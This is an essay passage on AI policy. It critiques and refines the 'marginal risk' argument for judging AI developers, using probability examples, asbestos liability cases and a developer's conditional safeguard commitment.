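*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, rejects judging AI developers by the risk they add. It compares them to laboratories doing dangerous virus research, one of which has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison is a weaker objection to marginal risk than it seems, because accidents at separate laboratories don't replace one another. A second laboratory with the same chance of an accident would raise the monthly risk from 1 to 1.99 percent, so a correct marginal calculation would attribute almost the full 1 percent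 to it.

The post's argument is stronger when the risks are large. In an example adapted from the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2 percent, and without any one of them it is 96 percent. Each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, but no sensible regulator would let any of them continue.

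Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could correctly argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the illness, but some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Courts may or may not treat AI developers the same way, but the example shows that responsibility need not depend on marginal effect.

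OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the other developer partly guards against this excuse. Suppose developer A has no safeguards, and developer B weakens its own until attackers succeed 9 percent of the time instead of 2. B is still more protective than A, and total risk doesn't change while every attacker uses A. But if A later adds safeguards as effective as B's original ones, attackers will move to B and succeed 9 percent of the time instead of 2. A developer that weakens its safeguards because of a competitor should therefore commit in advance to restoring them as soon as the competitor improves.
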